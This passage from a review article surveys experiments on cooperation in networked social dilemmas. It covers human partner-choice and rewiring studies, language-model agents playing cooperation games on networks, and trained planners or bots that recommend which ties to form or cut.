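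Ezaki, Masuda and two colleagues proposed this explanation in 2016, using learners with a fixed aspiration level. In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) compared several ways players might adjust how they respond to their neighbours, including copying those who earn more. They found that only reinforcement learning produced moody conditional cooperation.

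The model fits well only if the aspiration level is low. In the example, a learner with an aspiration of 1 receives less than that from mutual defection, so a single round of it raises the learner's probability of cooperating from 0.1 to 0.28. People in Madrid rarely returned to cooperation so easily. With an aspiration of zero, the payoff from mutual defection equals the aspiration, and the probability stays at 0.1.

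Part of the apparent effect of mood could also come from analysing different kinds of people together. Someone who cooperated in the last round is more likely to be a committed cooperator, and so to cooperate in the next, even if their own last action has no influence on them. Grujić and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing conditional cooperators separately, but people within that group can still differ.

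The reshuffled game in Madrid is evidence against a purely reward-based account. After cooperating, conditional cooperators were less likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated, whereas on a fixed lattice they were more likely to. A Bush–Mosteller learner would respond to a good payoff in the same way whether or not its neighbours were about to change. The players knew about the reshuffling and apparently understood that reciprocating made no sense. Learning from rewards may describe much of what people do from round to round, but they also use what they know about the game.

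### When people can choose their partners

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) let people change their ties in groups of about 20. Each group started with a fifth of all possible ties. A cooperator gave up 50 points per neighbour to give each of them 100, so b/c was 2. After each round, the computer randomly picked a share of all pairs and showed one member of each pair what the other had just done. That person could then cut the tie, or form one if there was none, without the other's consent.

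When the computer picked 10 per cent of pairs, cooperation declined much as it did on a fixed network or a randomly reshuffled one. When it picked 30 per cent, cooperation stayed high. People tended to cut ties to defectors and form them with cooperators, so a person who cooperated could expect better partners. Jordan and colleagues' analysis of the same data suggests that people understood this. They conclude that defectors in the 30 per cent condition were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their current neighbours did, perhaps to attract new ones. Across all rounds, however, neighbours' behaviour still had some influence.

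In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (2011), Fehl and colleagues also found more cooperation on changing networks. Participants played a separate repeated game with each partner and could break a tie after each interaction. They mostly broke ties with defectors, and the clusters that formed consisted mainly of cooperators.

The largest effects came when people could choose their own partners. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, ran 82 games of 12 rounds with 24 players each. Players could see everyone else's moves from up to five previous rounds. They could drop a partner without consent, but a new tie needed the other player's agreement. Each player began with five ties, either in four separate cliques or in a random network, and the starting network made little difference. When people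 could change partners every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80 and 100 per cent for most of the game, while on fixed networks it declined.

Cooperators rarely punished defectors by leaving them, and only 10 per cent of tie changes were deletions. When players could change partners every round, cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of proposals from defectors. Cooperators had more ties to each other than expected by chance, mainly because they avoided forming ties to defectors and because defectors seldom proposed ties to them.

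Players were reluctant to cut ties because of the payoffs. A cooperator gained 4 points from each cooperating partner and lost 1 to each defecting one, so with a limited number of changes it was better to add a cooperator than to drop a defector. Defectors earned 1 point even from each other, so they had no reason to cut ties. In the games with the most changes, almost everyone had ties to everyone else by the fourth round. When some players began to defect later, cooperators often defected too instead of cutting ties, and cooperation collapsed.

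Wang and colleagues then raised the loss from meeting a defector to 5 points and made two defectors who met lose 1 point each, so dropping a defector was worth more than adding a cooperator. The share of deletions rose to 22 per cent, and in seven of the nine games with changing ties, cooperation was above 90 per cent in at least nine of the 12 rounds. The larger loss helped cooperation because people cut ties with defectors, whereas on a fixed network such a loss would be expected to reduce it.

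In both versions, cooperation fell sharply near the end. Players knew how many rounds there were, and a good reputation has no value when there are no partners left to attract. Imitators and myopic best responders would not anticipate the end. Lucier and colleagues' agents, who weigh the gain from defecting against the ties they would lose, behave more like these players.

### A minimum speed or a best speed?

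The model of Santos and colleagues has a critical rewiring speed, and some other models have an intermediate optimum. The experiments seem to support both, except for one that supports neither. They are easier to compare if their speeds are expressed as W, the number of decisions about ties for each decision to cooperate or defect. For example, 20 people form 190 pairs, so reviewing 10 per cent of them takes 19 decisions per round, or 0.95 per person.

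| Experiment | Who picks the pair | W | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand, Arbesman and Christakis | Computer | 0.95 | Declined |
| Rand, Arbesman and Christakis | Computer | 2.85 | Stayed high |
| Wang and colleagues | Player | Up to 0.33 | Higher than on fixed networks |
| Wang and colleagues | Player | Up to 1, 3 or 5 | Higher still, with shrinking gains |
| Shirado and colleagues | Computer | 2.4 | Declined |
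| Shirado and colleagues | Computer | 5.6 | Held up best of nine speeds |
| Shirado and colleagues | Computer | 8 | Declined |

A minimum speed of about 1 to 3 would fit the first experiment, but Wang and colleagues found a significant benefit at a third of a decision per round. A decision helps more when people can choose whom it concerns. If the computer picks the pairs, most decisions are about ties that nobody wants to change, and a cooperator may wait several rounds for a chance to leave a particular defector. When 10 per cent of pairs are picked each round and either member is equally likely to decide, the average wait is 20 rounds. The minimum therefore seems to apply when ties are picked at random for review, not to people in general.

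The length of the games matters as well. Shirado and colleagues used the same payoffs and almost the same set-up as Rand, Arbesman and Christakis. When they reviewed 30 per cent of pairs per round, cooperation visibly declined over 15 rounds, whereas it had been stable at that rate in the earlier experiment. The earlier games had a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, so they lasted only five rounds on average, and cooperation may have seemed stable partly because they stopped early.

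Shirado and colleagues varied the share of pairs that could change their tie each round, testing nine rates from 0 to 100 per cent with ten groups of about 17 people at each. Cooperation started at around 65 per cent and held up best at 70 per cent. They attribute the peak to how fast cooperators cut ties to defectors compared with how fast defectors formed them again, which they could do without the cooperators' consent. When ties changed slowly, people wanted more partners and accepted defectors too. Between 70 and 90 per cent, cooperators cut ties to defectors faster than new ties between the two formed. At 100 per cent, defectors reconnected too often, and cooperators who could not get rid of them started to defect.

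This explanation depends on people being able to form ties without the other person's consent, as Shirado and colleagues acknowledge. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, a cooperator can refuse a tie with a defector, so faster change does not give defectors this advantage. Consistent with this, cooperation did not fall when Wang and colleagues let each player make up to 23 changes per round, although it was hardly higher than with five. The evidence for a best speed is therefore limited to networks where people can form ties without consent. Shirado and colleagues also emphasize the shape of the curve more than the exact position of its peak, which they could not locate precisely with ten groups per rate.

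These two experiments with random review used the same payoffs as Bara and colleagues' simulations, where imitators who compare payoffs should end up defecting however fast ties change. When ties changed at the best speed, people kept cooperating for 15 rounds, which is further evidence that they weren't imitating in this way. Shirado and colleagues' participants saw their neighbours' choices and how many people had cut ties with them, and both kinds of information could encourage cooperation without any comparison of earnings. How long cooperation would have lasted beyond 15 rounds is unknown.

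### Separate choices for each partner

Most of these experiments make people treat all neighbours alike, so cutting ties is the only way to punish one defector without hurting everyone else. In 2018, David Melamed and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, with 2,675 participants. When people could cooperate with one partner and defect against another, cooperation was as high on fixed networks as on changing ones. Weng and Lee's Q-learners could also treat each neighbour differently, because they kept a separate table for each one.

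The finding suggests that part of the benefit of rewiring in other experiments comes from a restriction that seldom exists outside the laboratory. A person can usually stop doing favours for one colleague without refusing the rest. But participants in Fehl and colleagues' experiment also played a separate game with each partner, and they still cooperated more when they could break ties. The two experiments differ in design, and it is unclear which differences matter.

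The 2018 experiment also varied the network's initial clustering. More clustering was associated with more cooperation when ties were fixed but not when they could change, which fits the idea that cooperators rely less on their neighbours for protection when they can leave a defector. Information about reputations influenced whom people chose as partners but did not raise cooperation. Unreliable information seems to harm cooperation more than missing information does. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World*, found that uncertainty about reputations significantly lowered cooperation and earnings. People forgave defectors more readily, and some took advantage of it.

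The effect of changing ties on cooperation also depends on whether people are prosocial or egoistic. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) first used a standard test to classify participants as one or the other. Changing ties raised cooperation among prosocial people but had no significant effect among egoists. If people cooperated only to attract profitable partners, egoists should have cooperated more too.

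When people can move only short distances, moving away from defectors is less effective than cutting ties to them. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, players moved around a square grid and played with whoever was next to them. Clusters of cooperators formed but soon dissolved, and mobility did not raise cooperation. On a grid, a defector can follow cooperators who move away, and they cannot refuse the defector as a neighbour.

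## What do language-model agents do on networks?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose an action in each round of a game. The program gives the model a prompt containing the rules and, usually, its neighbours' last actions. The model's parameters don't change during the game, so the agent can adapt only to what its prompt contains. It has no built-in rule for revising its actions. An experimenter can lead it to imitate by including the strategies of successful agents in the prompt, or to optimise by telling it to maximise its payoff, but without such prompting it may do neither. It also has tendencies, probably from training, such as cooperating by default or splitting a cost equally.

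### Habit or response?

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how far five recent models adapt to the game they are playing. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120 units, or 20 per player, all players lose what they have left with probability p. The group does best to reach the target if p is above one half and to contribute nothing if p is below it. When p is zero, contributing only reduces what a player keeps.

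When all six players used the same model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when there was no risk. Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that only their own payoff mattered:

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, told to maximise own payoff | p = 0.1, told the same | p = 0.9, told the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
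| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a low amount at low risk to an equal share at high risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed nearly the same amount whatever the risk. Yet in separate questions they mostly identified the strategy with the higher average payoff at each risk level, so a model's failure to adjust does not necessarily mean it misunderstood the game.

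The agents responded to their partners, but not as best responders would. When their five partners followed a script and always contributed the same amount, that amount explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in the agents' contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. But the agents played only 186 of 1,000 scripted games optimally, and in all of those the optimum was an equal share.

A lasting tie can encourage cooperation through reciprocity only if an agent treats a lasting partner differently from a stranger. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people in 100-round games. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both games, and Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B did so in more than 87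 per cent of rounds. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more when partners changed. The changing partners also had no memory of earlier rounds, so the two games differed in more than whether the partner stayed the same.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, often failed to retaliate against defectors. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 7B, tended to pursue short-term gains. A brief reminder in the prompt to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several of the reasoning models more reciprocal.

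### On the networks of a human experiment

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents on the two networks from the 2012 experiment with high-school students. They tested nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The payoffs were the same as in the human experiment (7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, otherwise 0). The prompts called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

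Cooperation varied widely between models. It also changed when the researchers used versions of the same Llama models with weakened alignment training, so it depends partly on training. Llama 4 (the 16x17b version) came closest to people's average cooperation on the lattice, and the researchers used it for the rest of the study. At least one of nine such different models was likely to come fairly close, so this match alone is weak evidence that Llama 4 behaves like people.

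Llama 4 did reproduce the early decline in cooperation and its later stabilisation, and its cooperation levels on the two fixed networks were similar. The table gives the average share of rounds in which an individual cooperated, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
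| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, reshuffled neighbours | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Uneven network, reshuffled neighbours | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

The agents on the lattice varied much less than people do in how often they cooperated. If every agent cooperated at random with probability 0.291 in each of 50 rounds, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates would be 0.064, only slightly below the 0.069 in the simulation.

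Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that chance can also largely explain why some people on the fixed lattice cooperated more than others, because a population of identical random players matched the distribution of human cooperation about as well as their best simulation did. But the cooperation rates of such players would have a standard deviation of only about 0.07 over 50 rounds, compared with 0.170 among people, so it seems more likely that neither population matched people well.

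The agents' conditional cooperation also differed from people's. On the fixed lattice, their chance of cooperating was off by an average of 0.39 after they had cooperated and 0.22 after they had defected. After defecting, they also responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the error after cooperating to 0.25. Llama 4's average cooperation was therefore similar to people's even though its behaviour was different, and the averages might no longer match if the payoffs or the network changed.

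### Agents with personalities

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave each of 50 agents one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types in its prompt. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and chose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour. Over 100 rounds, both agents cooperated on 52 per cent of ties in a regular network, 47 per cent in a scale-free network, and 46 and 44 per cent in two small-world networks, which are lattices with some ties moved at random.

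Qiu argues that the regular network confines defection to local clusters, while the random ties in small-world networks let defection spread. Qiu's measurements do not fit this explanation. The regular network had a clustering coefficient of 0.09, the lowest of the four networks, and the average distance between its agents was shorter than in the small-world network with fewer moved ties. It was apparently a random network in which every agent had the same number of ties, so its small advantage must have another cause, possibly chance.

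Hubs had a larger effect. On the scale-free network, cooperation was 43.8 per cent when personalities were random. It rose to 67.5 per cent when the best-connected tenth of agents had a sociable, considerate type, and fell to 28 per cent when they had a commanding, goal-oriented one. Under imitation, a hub affects its neighbours because they copy it. Here, each agent's prompt gave the neighbour's personality type, and even agents without a personality adjusted to it, so neighbours may have reacted to the hub's type. The hubs' own choices also directly affected a large share of all ties.

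Cooperation fell from about 45 to about 25 per cent when Qiu removed information about how many neighbours had cooperated. Removing an agent's history with each neighbour made almost no difference. These agents seem to have followed what was common among their neighbours more than they reciprocated.

### Keeping, cutting and adding ties

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025), eight agents started with $1.00 each and played for 16 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2. After each round, an agent was shown the last move of a randomly chosen agent and decided whether to keep or cut their tie if they were neighbours, or whether to add one if they were not.

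The starting network was a small-world, scale-free or classic random one. The table shows how often agents cooperated, with average starting degrees from the mixed groups:

| Agents | Small-world (6.25 ties each) | Scale-free (3.5 ties each) | Random (2.5 ties each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Mistral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All Llama 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| All Gemma 3 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| All Phi 3 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
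| Two of each | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The random network had the fewest ties, and in the mixed groups cooperation rose steadily as the number of ties fell. Having fewer ties may therefore explain the increase in cooperation that Fardnia and colleagues attribute to the random network's structure. Each of the eight agents could have at most seven ties, so the small-world network linked almost every pair of agents.

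The rules of the game also made cooperation harder in dense networks, because an agent had to defect when it could not afford to pay for all its neighbours. If nobody else cooperates, an agent with six neighbours pays $0.30 a round and can cooperate for only three rounds, while one with two neighbours can cooperate for ten. This could explain part of the difference for Gemma 3 and Phi 3. A fair test of the effect of random structure would compare networks with the same number of ties.

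The networks changed largely as they would if agents preferred cooperators. In the mixed groups, the average degree rose from 2.5 to 5 in the random network and from 3.5 to 5.75 in the scale-free one. Groups of Mistral or Llama 3 agents generally gained ties, while Gemma 3 groups lost them. It is unclear whether being able to change ties raised cooperation, because no group had fixed ties.

Cooperation also depended on the prompt. Agents cooperated 65 per cent of the time under a neutral prompt, 93 per cent when told to maximise society's wealth, and 89 per cent when told to maximise their own, though a myopic best responder with that last goal would always defect. The benefit of keeping good partners may have influenced the agents' choices, or the mention of wealth may have led them to give more weight to the gains from mutual cooperation.

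*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents more help in choosing partners. In the main experiments, 20 GPT-4o mini agents started without ties, some with prosocial descriptions and some with selfish ones. After each meeting, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to seek that partner again. It could also pass on gossip. These agents could act on a written judgement after one meeting, whereas Q-learners that rewire have to learn from their rewards which ties to cut.

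In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation over the last five rounds depended mainly on reputations:

| What agents could use | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% |
| Reputations only | 90% |
| Gossip only | 46% |
| Neither | 9% |

When agents had reputations, cooperators formed dense clusters and left defectors isolated. But agents also had to assess their own reputation after each meeting, which could make them cooperate even if they could not choose partners. Ren and colleagues did not test reputations on a fixed network, so their results don't separate the effect of partner choice from that of self-assessment. In a separate scenario about saving energy, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive. Agents who gossip this way may be slow to warn others about a defector.

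Agents sometimes choose partners for reasons other than how those partners behave. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) found that older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, mainly formed ties with others similar to themselves. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash agents knew only how many ties others had, and they favoured those with the most. If agents also choose this way in a cooperation game, a well-connected defector could keep attracting partners.

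Agents could also leave a partner in every tournament in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025). Agents using Qwen3 14B and Phi4 cooperated most when a tournament combined repeated games with rivalry between teams, but comparing the tournaments does not isolate the effect of leaving. The agents' stated goal also differed between tournaments (a high personal score, a high group score, or both), which could itself affect cooperation.

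### Strategies selected over generations

None of these network experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026. Experimenters have tested some newer models in populations without a network, where successful strategies spread over time. This spread is a form of imitation, but the experimenter imposes it, so the agents need not choose to copy anyone.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of 12 agents play a game over ten generations. In each round, half the agents could give some of their resources to a partner, who received twice the amount. Agents never met the same partner again, but donors saw how the recipient had behaved towards others. The richer half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations earned more than Gemini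 1.5 Flash populations, which earned more than GPT-4o populations. Earnings also varied between runs with the same model.

Such changes may come partly from the rewriting itself, and not only from selection, because a model may keep pushing a strategy in the same direction each time it rewrites it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents doing arithmetic. When inaccurate agents went bankrupt and their prompts were replaced with rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. When agents were replaced at random, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent, although this rise was not statistically significant in ten runs. Vallinder and Hughes had no control with random replacement, so their results do not separate selection from a bias in how models write new strategies.

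Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared four later models by asking each to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models turned the strategies into computer code, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. A population of 12 then evolved by birth-death updating until only one type remained. The table shows how often aggressive strategies took over under the standard prompt:

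| Model that wrote the strategies | 4 of 12 aggressive at first | 8 of 12 aggressive at first | 8 of 12, with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| If payoffs had no effect | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Cooperative strategies did well because they retaliated. Among the strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, an aggressive one and a cooperative one each earned 1.89 per round when they played each other, while two cooperative ones each earned 2.98. Random errors can set off retaliation between cooperators, which removes much of this advantage. The prompt mattered here too. When it described the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, aggressive strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash took over in 77 per cent of the runs that started with an aggressive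 majority and included random errors.

The models make no choices once their code is running, so these results describe the strategies they write, not how they would act if they played the game themselves. The results may also depend on how strategies spread. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues found worse outcomes with newer models in populations of hundreds of agents, under a different process of cultural evolution.

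Huynh and colleagues had language models play games, then used the payoffs to simulate imitation by the Fermi rule. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time under this selection, compared with 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed an equal share.

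Within a group, members who contribute less earn more because everyone shares the same pool and the same risk. In a larger population, low contributors lose this advantage if their groups fail more often and agents compare themselves with members of other groups.

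## Can a planner raise cooperation by choosing the ties?

People who choose their own partners have little reason to consider how their ties affect everyone else. A social planner, an outside party that sees the whole network, could consider those effects. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network for this role in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* and tested it on groups of people, who were free to reject its recommendations.

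### A planner trained on simulated people

Each group of 16 people played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In each round, each player made one choice that applied to all their neighbours. The ratio b/c was 2. After each round, the planner received the network and everyone's latest choice, then recommended which ties to form or break.

Training the planner by trial and error takes far more games than people could play, so McKee and colleagues used simulated players. Each had a fixed disposition to cooperate. After the first round, its chance of cooperating also depended on how many neighbours it had and how many of them cooperated. The simulated players were therefore conditional cooperators who ignored payoffs. The researchers fitted this behaviour, and the chance of accepting a recommendation, to data from their comparison groups. The planner's reward depended on the players'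 accumulated earnings and the quality of its recommendations. They trained thirty versions of the planner for up to 50 million rounds each. The versions learned similar policies, and the researchers tested one of the best with people.

Across all conditions, cooperation started at an average of 69.5 per cent. It rose significantly only under the trained planner:

| Recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
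|---|---|---|
| None (fixed ties) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Change a random 30% of pairs | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separate defectors from cooperators, then connect cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The trained planner almost always recommended a tie between two cooperators and the removal of a tie between two defectors. Its recommendations for mixed pairs, a cooperator and a defector, changed during the game. The average defector got 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, and 0.9 in the last four. The planner also became more likely to recommend breaking mixed ties. This may be because players who still defect late in a game are probably less responsive to their neighbours.

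The result was a core of well-connected cooperators, with most defectors at the edge. By the final round, cooperators had about six more ties than defectors. The defectors' few neighbours were nearly all cooperators, so the two groups were not separated and assortment was close to zero.

McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated this policy. The probability that it recommended breaking a mixed tie rose from 4.8 per cent in the first round to 72.2 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule raised cooperation about as much as the neural-network planner had. They also used two other planners to test whether dense networks alone were enough. One matched the neural-network planner's density but ignored people's choices, and the other made the network as dense as possible. Cooperation fell under both, and faster under the second.

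### Why defectors need few neighbours

Conditional cooperation can explain why this policy works. Suppose that 12 of 16 people cooperate, that b = 2 and c = 1, and that people switch with the probabilities Shirado, Fu and colleagues fitted in their 2013 experiment. In the last arrangement below, all cooperators are tied to one another and each defector is tied to six of them, so each cooperator has two defecting neighbours.

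| Arrangement | Cooperators who stop | Defectors who start | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tied to everyone | 2.08 | 1.85 | 7 | 24 |
| Two separate groups | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11 | 0 |
| Defectors at the edge | 1.29 | 2.35 | 9 | 12 |

Separating defectors from cooperators protects the cooperators, but the defectors then have only other defectors as neighbours and seldom change. When defectors are placed at the edge of the network, each has only cooperators as neighbours, and the group gains about one cooperator per round. Under these probabilities, a defector with 12 cooperating neighbours would be no more likely to cooperate than one with six, but twice as many cooperators would be exposed to it.

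People also seem to cooperate less when they have many neighbours. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* attributes free-riding in larger groups to people feeling that their own contribution makes less difference.

The last two columns show why the same arrangement could fail among imitators. Defectors at the edge earn more than cooperators, so agents who compare total payoffs would copy them. Cooperation rose in McKee and colleagues' experiment even though defectors, on average, always earned at least as much as cooperators. This is further evidence that people were not simply copying high earners.

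A planner could adapt the arrangement for imitators by giving each defector only four ties. The defector would then earn 8 and a cooperator about 9.7. But each mixed tie adds b − c to the group's total earnings, so a planner rewarded for that total has a reason to keep more mixed ties.

### Bots that suggest cutting ties

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used simple programs instead of a trained planner. Their groups also had 16 people and a b/c of 2, but played 30 rounds. In most conditions, each person had a tie to one bot, which always cooperated. In every round, the bot could offer its neighbour a chance to form or break a tie with another person. There were eight groups per condition:

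| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a random tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a tie to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that cooperated or played tit-for-tat without making offers did not stop the decline. The successful bots helped partly by giving people extra chances to change ties. Without bots, each person made about 0.4 decisions about ties per round, and the bots' offers raised this to about 1.4. Random offers were enough to keep cooperation steady, but the same number of offers to connect with cooperators did not help, so it also matters which ties change.

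The offers to cut ties to defectors still worked when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

Shirado and Christakis also tested a single bot with five ties. It cut ties to neighbours who defected and connected to cooperators instead. It then offered these cooperators a chance to cut a tie to a defector or, if they had no defecting neighbours, to connect with another cooperator. The bot substantially raised cooperation compared with groups without bots.

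Bots that only play the game might help under other conditions. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) added programmed agents at random positions to a theoretical model of evolution on networks. They found that cooperation was highest with an intermediate share of these agents.

### Separation or reintegration?

Connecting people with cooperators lowered cooperation in Shirado and Christakis's experiment, but connecting defectors with cooperators was part of the most successful policy in McKee and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because of what happened to defectors' other ties. Shirado and Christakis's bots that offered new ties never offered to remove any, so defectors could gain cooperating neighbours and keep their defecting ones, while cooperators gained more defecting neighbours. McKee and colleagues'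 planner also broke ties between defectors and gradually removed those between defectors and cooperators.

The bots that offered to cut ties did not completely separate cooperators from defectors either. They made the same offer to both, so a defector could drop its defecting neighbours and keep the cooperating ones. The separation rule that McKee and colleagues tested left ties between defectors in place, which may be why it did worse. No experiment has changed only this part of the policy, so this explanation is untested.

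Complete separation works only if defectors respond to lower earnings. A reward learner might discover that cooperating brings its partners back. An imitator might copy richer cooperators, but only if it still has a tie to one. Reintegration works only if defectors will cooperate when their neighbours do. Neither approach would work with myopic best responders, who defect whatever their neighbours do.

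In *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems*, Chen and Heydari (2024) trained a planner that could add or remove one tie per step in a network of 20 agents that could copy higher-earning neighbours. When no agent copied, the planner built a core of cooperators with defectors around it. When each agent considered copying a neighbour in half of the steps, the planner concentrated on cutting ties between cooperators and defectors, and ten of 13 cooperators remained in an example run. When every agent considered copying in every step, there was only one tie change for every 20 copying decisions, and all the agents had become defectors by the middle of the run.

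The payoffs also made the planner's task harder. Two cooperators lost 0.5 each when they met, two defectors lost 3 each, and a defector who met a cooperator lost nothing. Agents compared total payoffs, so a cooperator with ten cooperating neighbours (−5) looked worse than a defector with one defecting neighbour (−3). In most models of rewiring, cooperators gain from having more partners, but here each new partner made them less attractive to copy. The collapse therefore doesn't show that planners generally fail among fast imitators.

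When agents imitate one another, a planner can also change their payoffs directly. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) left the ties fixed and trained a planner to divide shared resources among agents who imitate by the Fermi rule. Cooperation fell to nearly zero when everyone got an equal share and stayed near 50 per cent when shares were proportional to contributions. The trained planner raised it to nearly 100 per cent on scale-free networks.

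### Planners for language-model agents

Some recent work on language-model agents changes what agents see or hear instead of changing their ties. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), a language model observes a population from outside and tries to influence selected agents. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied who could observe whom among ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared fixed designs and did not train a planner. In a game where agents contributed to a shared pot, groups did best when agents saw nobody else's past actions, because low contributions spread between agents who could observe one another.

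Ilami and Heydari also compared four networks with the same number of observation links. In the three games where private and common interests conflicted, the worst was a "barbell", two clusters joined by a narrow bridge. The group's total payoff there was 13 to 33 per cent lower than on the best network. All ten agents played in the same group, whomever they observed, so cooperators in a cluster could not direct the benefits towards one another. The comparison was therefore not a test of network reciprocity, although Ilami and Heydari argue that it reverses the usual idea that clusters protect cooperation.

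McKee and colleagues' policy might not work with language-model agents, because it needs cooperators to start with. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas. If nearly every agent defects, a planner has no cooperative neighbourhoods to place defectors in. Huynh and colleagues found that some models do respond to their partners' contributions, so a planner might succeed if a group already had enough cooperators.

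### What a planner needs to know

McKee and colleagues' planner needed to know the whole network and everyone's last choice, while the bots that offered to cut ties needed to know only the last choices of their neighbour's neighbours. Shirado and Christakis did not test how accurate this information has to be.

A planner also needs a realistic model of how people respond. McKee and colleagues already had data from people playing the same game. Even their simple rule depends on this knowledge, since its schedule for breaking mixed ties was designed for 15 rounds. It is unclear how quickly a planner should break these ties when a group's interactions have no fixed end.

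Players may change their behaviour once they understand the planner's policy. If the planner looks only at the last round, a player could cooperate just often enough to get good partners. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe a similar problem in auctions, where bidders may misstate what an item is worth to them.

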